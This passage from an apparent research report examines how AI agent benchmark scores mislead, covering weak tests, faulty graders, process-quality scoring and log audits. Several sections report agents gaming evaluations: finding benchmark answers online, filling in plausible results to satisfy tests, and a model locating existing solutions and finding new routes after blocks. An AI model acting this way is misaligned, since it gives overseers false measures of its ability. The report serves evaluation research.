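| C | 992 | 2 to 4 | 0.1% |
| D | 941 | 3 to 5 | 0% |
| E | 877 | 4 to 5 | 0% |

The arena withholds an agent's fitted rating until the agent has taken part in 30 comparisons. It also omits intervals when too few people have voted, because one person's votes tend to reflect the same preferences. If three people had cast all 211 votes, the table would have no intervals.

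Kovuru and Jannu draw each rating independently, which probably makes their bands slightly too narrow, although they say the bands are too wide if anything. The arena measures ratings relative to the average, so when one agent's estimate is too high, the others' tend to be too low. This makes the gaps between agents less certain than independent draws imply. In the example, A's chance of being ahead of B would drop from about 97% to about 96%. All of the paper's figures are illustrative, so they don't show how wide the bands are on the live leaderboard.

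### What the released scores leave out

These calculations all use entries that developers chose to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes what can happen earlier, when developers privately test many variants of a model.

In the earlier example, a developer who submitted the best of ten equally good versions gained about two points, even though the versions tended to pass the same tasks. Because a bootstrap starts from the published score, it can estimate how much the entry gained from being compared with other published entries, but not from being chosen over nine unpublished versions. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting, repeated submissions and training on the test tasks as biases that their correction does not cover.

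A developer can reveal the first of these by stating how many versions it tried. A more dependable check is to score the published version on new tasks. The maintenance contest ran a similar check. Teams could make up to 50 attempts, and the organisers then ran each team's best public submission in each track on hidden tasks. In planning, the average score dropped from 54.0 to 42.7. In execution, the average barely changed (54.6 to 53.2), but the teams' order changed. The leading team fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6.

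Selection is only one possible reason for these changes, because the hidden tasks also involved equipment types that the public tasks did not. Patel and colleagues conclude from a correlation of −0.13 that public execution scores do not predict hidden ones. With only 13 teams, however, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible.

The calculations also count every 1 in the table as a success. Like repeated runs, resampling can't show whether the agent broke a rule or got a wrong patch past the tests, because the table doesn't contain the patch or the trajectory. An agent that regularly benefits from a weak test may even be alone in the top tier with a narrow interval.

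## Rechecking accepted results: stronger tests, reviewers and log audits

Finding out which passes an agent earned requires rechecking the patch, the final database or the log. Researchers have done this by writing stricter tests, consulting the software's maintainers, recomputing scores from raw records and reading logs of the agents' actions.

### Stricter tests for patches that passed

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds tests to SWE-bench Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. GPT-4o reads the issue and the existing tests, picks where in the code a new test belongs, and writes it. A program then runs the new test on the developers' fix and on the agents' patches that passed the old tests. If a patch behaves differently from the fix, two of the researchers inspect the case and decide whether the old tests were too weak.

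One task required fixing a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python library for charts, so that it could handle missing data. The original test only covered data with missing values in both variables. A patch by IBM's agent passed it, but raised an error when only one variable had missing values.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 23 of the Lite tasks and 26 of the Verified tasks. On those tasks, 170 of 599 accepted patches in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified were wrong. They also repaired the program that extracts test results from the log, which sometimes read a stray message as the name of a test. This fault affected the records of more than half the tasks in both sets, but it caused only 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified to be accepted. Some patches were affected by both problems, and counting those once gives a total of 345 wrong patches.

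After rescoring, 18 of 44 agents on Lite (41%) and 11 of 45 on Verified (24%) changed rank. At the top of Verified, Amazon's Q Developer lost seven patches and its closest rival, devlo, lost three, which turned a lead of four tasks into a tie. Most changes were small. On Lite, the top six kept their places, no agent moved more than three places, and only agents that had started within four tasks of each other swapped.

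Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, a later study with the same first author, went after the tests more aggressively. They collected 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 and had GPT-5 strengthen the tests in two stages:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue and the developers' fix, loosens any that depend on incidental details of that fix, and adds tests for related lines of code that no test has run yet.
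2. It writes "mutants", altered versions of the developers' fix that still pass the original tests but may contain a subtle mistake. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is correct. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test to catch it. If a correct one fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 20%, and affected 251 of the 500 tasks. These are the results for the original top five:

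| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Change of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th |

TRAE lost 83 tasks and live-SWE-agent lost 60. That difference of 23 tasks easily outweighed TRAE's original lead of 7.

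All 30 agents changed rank under the new tests, but that count is a poor measure of disorder in a crowded table. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied UTBoost's tests to the same patches, 24 agents changed rank even though the average score dropped by only 0.7 points. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with the new tests, so the new tests changed the order much more.

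If a model can see the developers' fix when it writes tests, the tests may require things that only that fix does. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53 of them and corrected them. With those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches (15%), and the correlation between the rankings is 0.86. They also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand, attributing 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes. The size of the drop in scores depends partly on which model writes the tests. In a trial on 50 tasks, tests written by GLM-4.7, an open model, lowered the average score by 15.9 points, while tests written by GPT-5 lowered it by 19.4.

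Whether a patch is "wrong" can also be a matter of opinion. Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise one Django issue as a request for a new way to pass the database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches skip this step and fail the new test, which uses passwords that are not text. The conversion prevents a real error, but the summary doesn't mention non-text passwords, and a reasonable reviewer might have accepted a patch without the conversion.

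### Correct patches that failed

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not share. In another 26, they checked for behaviour that the issue did not specify.

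In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function crashes the tests. In a SymPy task, the developers' original change fixed three issues. The agent sees a description of only one, but the tests cover all three.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not estimate the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If the reviewers were right about those 82, the true share is at least 16.4%, and it could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

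When a task has an unfair test, a model that was trained on the fix can pass while an equally capable model that was not trained on it fails. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not explicitly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of the benchmark's tasks or fixes.

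OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken (27% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers looked at each task and judged 249 to be broken (34%). The engineers chose tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

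On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Yu, Cao and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified. Their finding that the original tests are far too lenient is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many are too strict, because the two teams examined different cases. Yu, Cao and colleagues re-examined only patches that had passed, so they could find only false passes. OpenAI's audit of Verified started from tasks that a strong model kept failing, where wrong rejections are most likely. A single test can also be both too strict and too lenient, for instance if it requires a particular function name but hardly checks the function's output. Neither team estimates both error rates for each agent, so nobody can apply the grader-error formula to their results.

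### An agent that does nothing

Customer-service benchmarks have false passes too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, describes an agent that ends every τ-bench task without doing anything. The agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

τ-bench checks only the final database and any required text, so an agent can pass without taking the right steps. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that never looks up the ticket also passes if it leaves the database unchanged and the task requires no particular text. Requiring text as short as "4" doesn't help much, because an agent can include it by sending the customer all the data it has.

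Repeating the runs would not expose the do-nothing agent, because it passes the same airline tasks every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. No developer would submit such an agent, but real agents differ in how readily they give up, and one that gives up when confused will get credit for some of the same tasks. Some of that credit is deserved, since doing nothing is better than issuing a forbidden refund. But the score is the same whether an agent checked the policy and refused or gave up because it was confused.

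### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers might reject a patch even if it passes every test. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. The models ranged from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

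The maintainers received these patches mixed with 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged. Nobody told them where any patch came from. They reviewed each one as they normally would, except that they ignored missing tests, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

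Some of those patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Many others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so they were not false passes in the strict sense. GPT-5's patches were noticeably worse in style and conventions than those of the Claude models, so the choice between tests and reviewers could affect the order. The researchers also expressed both sets of results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's was 39 minutes when judged by tests, the second longest of the five, but 2 minutes when judged by the maintainers, level with the oldest model. These estimates are very rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary enough in length, and the researchers draw a firm conclusion only about the overall gap between tests and maintainers.

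The comparison with people is also imperfect. The models had one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after reviewers comment. The maintainers worked without their normal automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The researchers therefore don't conclude that the models can't write patches maintainers would accept, and expect better prompting to remove many of the faults.

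In a side check, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one task. That is far below the rate of unfair tests in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had selected tasks that models often fail, and the 31 patches were not a random sample either.

### Runs that the grader never scored

Sometimes the tests and rules are fine, but the code that applies them has an error. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) built HAL, a common system for running agents, and published the logs of 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used HAL's archives to recompute the leaderboard's τ-bench airline results without rerunning any agents.

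The leaderboard has results for nine models under two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one for general use (Generalist). On the 41 airline tasks whose reference solution uses the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are much less accurate.

But τ-bench calculates a result only when the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer signals that it has finished. The Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped before either happened, so the system recorded a failure without comparing the databases. The grader evaluated 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

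Liu replayed the actions from the unscored runs and applied the benchmark's own rule to the resulting databases. The Generalist's overall score rose from 30% to 43%, which put it level with Tool-Calling. The effect varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
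| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, and overtakes it only with Gemini. Regrading also changed the order of the models. With the Generalist scaffold, o4-mini was 2 points behind GPT-4.1 in the published results and 11 points ahead after regrading. Across the 27 archived runs of the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 pairs of runs changed order. Each model's score comes from only one or two runs of about 41 tasks, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

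Most of the credit that the Generalist regained came from tasks whose solution only reads the database. τ-bench passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged on these tasks, even one that does nothing. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly accepted runs of those tasks. Liu's correction therefore applies the same rule to both scaffolds but leaves that rule as lenient as before. The correction also covers only the airline benchmark. On two other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues report that specialised scaffolds beat the Generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on research reproduction and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

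Liu found two more faults in HAL's records. One affected costs, which the leaderboard plots against accuracy. Of 134 runs with logs, HAL listed 70 at exactly double their true cost because it counted the same model calls twice, and 46 at the correct cost. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99.

The other fault affected the trajectories. The grader runs the reference solution to work out what the database should look like, and the archive stored those steps as if the agent had taken them. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the complete correct sequence appears even though the agent used no tools. A process-aware metric calculated from these records would credit the agent with the grader's work.

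Scores can also change when a benchmark's maintainers update the grader. Liu regraded saved runs from τ²-bench with several versions of its grading code. An announced correction to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and regrading older runs with the new criteria reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the telecom tasks, a fault in the regrading command lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points, but the command still printed ordinary-looking scores and did not stop with an error.

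HAL's maintainers reproduced all three faults in their system and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks, but they left the published numbers unchanged. Liu also had to correct the audit, because an early version missed 73 Generalist runs that the grader had scored. One very easy remedy Liu proposes is to print the percentage graded next to each score. Readers would have known to be suspicious of the Generalist's score of 30% if the leaderboard had printed "51% graded" beside it.

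### Reading the logs

Kapoor and colleagues also examined what agents did during 1,634 runs from three benchmarks, which test web research (AssistantBench), scientific programming (SciCode) and the reproduction of published results (CORE-Bench). They used Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for behaviour that a researcher has described.

Some agents had taken shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents guessed from common patterns instead of doing the search, or filled in plausible results to satisfy the tests. According to the logs, agents had also run into at least one obstacle that was not their fault, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the failed tasks, though these obstacles may not have caused the failures.

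Failures that all score zero can do very different amounts of harm. An agent that declines to answer does little harm, while one that leaks a customer's card details may do a great deal. In the flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card.

A τ-bench scaffold from the benchmark's official repository gives the agent worked examples that include actual benchmark tasks. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this after paying for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold from their analysis. They could not have detected the problem from an ordinary pass rate.

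They checked Docent by reading a sample of the runs it had flagged. The sample shows how often a flag is correct, but not how many shortcuts the tool missed, so the eight cases are better read as a minimum.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes another case in which reading the logs discredited a high score. The three work at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. Over one weekend, the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model they were training jumped by 20%, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. They became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped similarly.

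The developers read the runs and found that the agent had been locating existing solutions instead of writing its own. They blocked the route it had used but found others when they read further, and they could not block some of these without removing tools the agent needs for legitimate work. They found the same kind of behaviour in other developers' agents and on several benchmarks. They don't report the model's score without the illegitimate runs, so it isn't clear how much of the jump in its score was real.

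Adams and colleagues also found cases that were hard to classify. In one run, an agent consulted published code for a problem related to its task. Programmers routinely do this, and recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is part of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

They then added a sentence to the task instructions forbidding agents from copying solutions to the specific task. In early tests, this reduced copying but did not eliminate it. It also made penalties fairer, because an agent that still copies has broken an explicit rule. They are building language-model judges to detect known kinds of cheating, and continue to read samples of runs because the judges will miss new kinds.

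### How to score a run that cheated

Once an audit has identified the runs in which an agent cheated, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Let h be the share of runs that pass honestly and x the share that pass by cheating. The score is h + x if cheating runs count as successes, h if they count as failures, and h / (1 − x) if the evaluator leaves them out.

Suppose agent E passes 60% of its runs honestly and another 20% by cheating, while agent F passes 70% honestly and never cheats:

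| Treatment of cheating runs | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 80% | 70% |
| Leave out | 75% | 70% |
| Count as failures | 60% | 70% |

E is ahead under two of the rules and behind under the third. Counting the runs as failures gives the share of results that would be usable to someone who rejects copied work. It may underestimate E's ability, since E might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the runs out gives a fair estimate of E's ability only if E cheats about as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If E cheats mainly when it is stuck, this removes the hardest tasks from E's test but not from F's. Counting the runs as successes is hard to defend as a measure of skill, but leaderboards do this when nobody reads the logs.

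An evaluator could also close the leak and rerun the tasks. This is the most informative option when it works, but it costs more, and Poolside's agent found other routes after the first was closed.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, faced this choice in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. Such scoring choices can change a time horizon much more than a pass rate, because the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and for a strong model a few runs on the longest tasks may determine that length. A rival with a time horizon of 20 hours and no cheating would be well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the lowest estimate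 and far behind it on the other two.

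## Scoring how coding agents reach a passing patch

An agent that passes without cheating and with a correct patch may have gone straight to the fault or stumbled on a fix after many failed edits. Sahoo and colleagues built AgentLens to tell these passes apart. The program scores a coding agent's run from its log. It compares each run with others that passed the same task and labels a pass "lucky" if the score is low enough.

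### Labelling the actions

AgentLens first uses fixed rules, not a language model, to give every action in the log one of four labels. Searching and reading files is exploration, editing source code is implementation, running tests is verification, and planning or bookkeeping is orchestration.

An action's label can depend on what came before it. Reading a file is normally exploration, but re-reading a file the agent has edited is verification. A text search is always exploration because it does not test an edit.

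To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions and reached a consensus on 192. AgentLens's labels matched the consensus on 180 of those. In 9 of its 12 errors, it wrongly counted an action as verification, so it probably gives agents slightly too much credit for checking their work.

### Building a reference graph

AgentLens merges five passing runs of a task into a graph called a prefix tree acceptor, because a single good run would be too narrow a standard. Runs that begin with the same actions share a path until they diverge. Two actions count as the same if, for example, they concern the same function or run similar search commands. AgentLens never scores a run against a graph that includes that run.

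Suppose the agent begins every passing run of some task by searching for a function and reading it. In some runs it then reads the function's tests, edits the function and runs the tests. In the others it edits the code that calls the function. The graph of these runs has a shared beginning and two branches.

Two new runs pass. The orderly run searches for the function, reads it, edits it and runs the tests. The disorderly run reads an unrelated file, makes three nearly identical edits to the function, reads another unrelated file, edits the function again and stops. The same five-step path through the graph is closest to both runs: search, read the function, read its tests, edit, run the tests.

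The orderly run took four of those five steps, so its coverage is 80%. The disorderly run took only one, the edit, so its coverage is 20%.

AgentLens also calculates how steadily a run moved forward:

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

The orderly run never went back to an earlier phase, so its coherence is 1. The disorderly run made five moves between its six actions: two forward from reading to editing, one back from editing to reading, and two blind retries. Its coherence is therefore 2/3 × 3/5, or 0.40.

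The quality score combines six parts:

| Part | Weight | Orderly run | Disorderly run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the closest path | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| Coherence | 25% | 100 | 40 |
| Phases of the path with at least one matching step | 18% | 100 | 33 |
| Similarity of the sequence of phases | 12% | 80 | 50 |
| Steps matched in order, less credit for extra steps | 10% | 89 | 18 |
| Passed the tests | 10% | 100 | 100 |
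| Quality score | | 91 | 39 |

A pass is "ideal" at 70 or above, "solid" from 47 to 70 and "lucky" below 47. The disorderly run would be a lucky pass even if its final patch were identical to the other run's.

### What the lucky passes look like

Sahoo and colleagues ran eight language models in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They built graphs only for tasks with at least five passing runs, and say this excluded 13 tasks. The remaining 47 tasks had 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. But 253 passing runs are missing from the analysis, and 13 tasks with fewer than five passes each could account for at most 52 of them.

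Of the 1,136 passes, AgentLens rated 229 ideal (20.2%), 785 solid (69.1%) and 122 lucky (10.7%). The lucky share ranged from 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A second set of rules sorted the lucky passes into five categories:

| Category | Lucky passes | Average steps | Average tokens | No verification at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3 | 34,000 | 100% |
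| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 36 | 857,000 | 40% |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12 | 162,000 | 44% |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50 | 1,377,000 | 20% |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 16 | 233,000 | 13% |

Models tended to be lucky in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal passes, in which the agent makes a quick edit and stops without testing it. GPT-4.1 produced the most brute-force passes and all five cases of excessive exploration. In one, it made a one-line repair to Django and ran the tests successfully at step 43, then looked through the same directories for 57 more steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens. The two Codex models, OpenAI's versions of GPT-5 for programming, produced 26 of the 41 incomplete implementations.

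The 15 "divergent but valid" passes were not lucky in the ordinary sense, because they took a legitimate route that the graph did not contain. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, then fixed it and tested the fix. The run scored 37 because it covered only 11% of the reference path.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the 41 incomplete implementations as partial repairs that passed because of weak tests, which would make them false passes. But AgentLens derives this from the log, and nobody reports having checked the patches with stronger tests. Without these two categories, 66 lucky passes remain, or 5.8% of all passes.

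One task from the Python library Requests accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. In at least two of them, the agent apparently never edited the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex stopped after writing a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps searching and reading. If a test fails on the original code, a run should not be able to pass it without changing that code. Either the original code already passes the tests or the log is missing an edit. Either way, the low score does not show that the agent reached a good patch by luck.

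### Does the ranking change?

Sahoo and colleagues report that ranking the models by quality score instead of pass rate moves every one of them, some by as many as five places. Their quality score for a model is the average over its passing runs only. The fourth column below shows a different calculation, the pass rate multiplied by the share of passes that were not lucky:

| Model | Pass rate | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate without lucky passes | Quality score (rank) |
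|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 87.5% | 66.2 (1st by pass rate, now 2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 85.9% | 67.4 (2nd, now 1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | 62.8% | 56.7 (3rd, now 6th) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | 52.1% | 56.1 (4th, now 7th) |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 46.0% | 54.7 (5th, now 8th) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | 38.9% | 58.3 (6th, now 5th) |
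| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | 39.6% | 59.2 (7th, now 4th) |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | 33.5% | 63.4 (8th, now 3rd) |

The quality score reverses the order of 13 of the 28 pairs of models. GPT-4o rises from last place to third because the average excludes the 65% of its runs that failed. The score shows that GPT-4o works tidily when it succeeds, but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

Removing the lucky passes reverses the order of only one pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex. Gemini's new lead is 0.7 points, or about two runs out of roughly 245 per model, so chance could easily explain it. This is the gated score from earlier in the report, with "not lucky" as the only condition. Even with that one condition it is harsh, because it gives no credit for a working patch with an untidy history.

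The order barely changes because most of the models are far apart. Claude Opus 4.6 loses more than 14 points and still leads GPT-5.2-Codex by over 10. The same lucky shares would matter much more near the top of a crowded leaderboard. An agent that passes 78% of tasks with Opus 4.6's lucky share would drop to 63%, well behind one that passes 77% with Opus 4.5's lucky share. In this data, the two closely matched leaders, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had only three lucky passes combined.

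Sahoo and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o rose simply because it had solved easier tasks. On the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, the models' order by quality score was unchanged. Across all 47 tasks, a task's difficulty was uncorrelated with the average quality of its passes. Easier tasks therefore probably do not explain GPT-4o's high score.

They then averaged the quality score over every run, including failures. GPT-4o came fourth with 52.8 points, ahead of GPT-5.2-Codex with 49.5, although GPT-5.2-Codex passes nearly twice as often. Passing the tests is worth only 10 points out of 100, so a tidy failure can score almost as well as an untidy success. For example, GPT-4o's failed runs averaged 47.1, while GPT-4.1's successful runs averaged 54.7. Someone who needs working patches would give passing more weight, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend the quality score as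 a complement to the pass rate, not a replacement.

### How well the score identifies luck

The border between solid and lucky comes from a different score. On a separate pilot set of 278 runs, Sahoo and colleagues built a combined score from four signals:

combined score = 0.20 · alignment + 0.15 · coverage + 0.30 · coherence + 0.35 · timing

Alignment is the share of steps matched in order, and timing is how closely the mix of phases in each third of the run resembles the reference. The paper uses the weights that best separated passing runs from failing ones, and the best dividing line on the resulting score was 46.4. It rounds this up to 47 and applies it to the quality score. That score has other ingredients and gives every passing run a 10-point bonus, so the same cutoff need not be meaningful there.

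The idea behind the border is still reasonable. A low-scoring pass resembles a typical failure, which is some reason to suspect that the agent was lucky. The strength of that reason depends on how well the score separates passes from failures. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.766 on the 1,815 runs.

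A simpler method, which compares each run with individual passing runs and keeps the best match, did slightly better than the merged graph, with an AUROC of 0.805. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the graph because it also shows where a run left the known routes and which steps were wasted. That is a good reason to use the graph for debugging, but it has no demonstrated advantage for predicting success.

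The significance tests are also hard to believe. Alignment alone has an AUROC of 0.710, yet Sahoo and colleagues report that it does not significantly separate passes from failures (p = 0.196). With 1,136 passes and 679 failures, that AUROC would be about 15 standard errors above the 0.5 expected by chance. The tests must have used a much smaller sample or contain a mistake.

Wasted effort doesn't separate the tiers in the way the name "lucky" suggests:

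| Type of waste | Ideal passes that contain it | Lucky passes that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to an earlier phase in a loop | 47.6% | 18.0% |
| Blind retries | 44.5% | 39.3% |
| Redundant steps | 57.2% | 24.6% |
| Repeating cycles of actions | 41.5% | 15.6% |

Blind retries wasted 11.4 steps in the lucky passes that had them, compared with 2.7. But across all types of waste, the average ideal pass wasted about 13 steps and the average lucky pass about 7. Sahoo and colleagues explain that ideal runs are longer and more thorough, so they may well waste a smaller share of their steps. Even so, many lucky passes score low because they leave out steps or take an unusual route, not because they waste steps.

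Sahoo and colleagues give missing verification as a reason for the low score in 94.3% of lucky passes, but only 57 of the 122 contain no verification at all. The other passes marked this way presumably did less of it than the reference runs.

The lucky share also depends on which runs go into the graphs. It fell from 10.7% to 8.3% when Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs from a new selection of passing runs, leaving out any by the model being scored. It rose to 9.2% when they also excluded lucky passes. The order of the models by quality score changed little in these tests. However, all of the runs used the OpenHands scaffold, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed fewer tasks than the much older GPT-4.1, so the models' lucky shares may partly reflect how well each works with OpenHands.

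### Measuring process without reference to success

AgentLens bases its standard of good work on runs that passed, so that standard can include the agents' habits in those runs. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Graphectory, a tool that avoids this by turning a single run into a graph without using the test result or any other run. Each distinct action is a point, and arrows show the order of the agent's actions. When the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to the same point, forming a loop. Other links show how the agent moved between directories, files and blocks of code.

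Graphectory measures six properties of this graph, including the number of distinct actions, the number of loops and their average length. It also represents each run as a string of phases: L for locating the fault, P for patching and V for validation. In one Django task, two models using the SWE-agent scaffold produced almost the same successful patch. The run by Devstral, a small coding model, was L₅P₅LPV, or five search steps, five edits, another search, another edit and a test. DeepSeek-V3's run was L₆P, or six search steps and one edit, and it never tested the result.

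Neither run is clearly better. Devstral repeated a failed edit but checked its work, while DeepSeek was quick but did not check its work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their counts measure effort and cannot alone show whether that effort was useful. AgentLens assesses such runs by comparing them with other successful runs, which risks penalising a good but unusual approach.

Liu and colleagues used Graphectory, which represents each run as a graph, to analyse 4,000 runs from four models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs generally had larger graphs with more loops. However, successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4, one of the strongest models, were also complex because it read more of the code and tested its patches several times. Inefficient patterns such as reopening the same file were common in successful runs too, and Claude Sonnet 4 had more of them.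 A leaderboard that deducted points for loops would have penalised the model for habits that may have helped it succeed.

Other studies also find that long or repetitive runs are ambiguous. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that when several agents attempt the same task, the successful ones tend to take more steps. Failed runs look longer in comparisons that ignore task difficulty, partly because agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps whatever the result.

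In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) looked for ten warning signs in 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The most dependable was a search loop, in which the agent made at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. It appeared in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. A final test was missing from 58% of failed runs and 63% of successful ones, so skipping it did not predict failure on this benchmark. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, missing final tests were more common among failed runs. Shu and colleagues use the signs to identify runs worth inspecting, not to predict the result of a single run.

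The share of passes that seem unsound depends heavily on the definition. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports that 51% of 1,294 successful runs by agents that operate a graphical interface contained at least one loop or departure from the expected path. That is nearly five times the share of passes that AgentLens classes as lucky, but it counts runs with even a brief lapse, and the tasks are different. Neither figure estimates how many passes an agent could not repeat.

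### Would a lucky pass fail the next time?

The case against lucky passes depends largely on the prediction that an agent which succeeds through a weak process will fail more often when it repeats the task or tries a new one. No published study appears to have tested this directly. Sahoo and colleagues report how lucky passes differ from other passes in their logs, cost and category, but not how often the same model succeeded in its other attempts at the same task.

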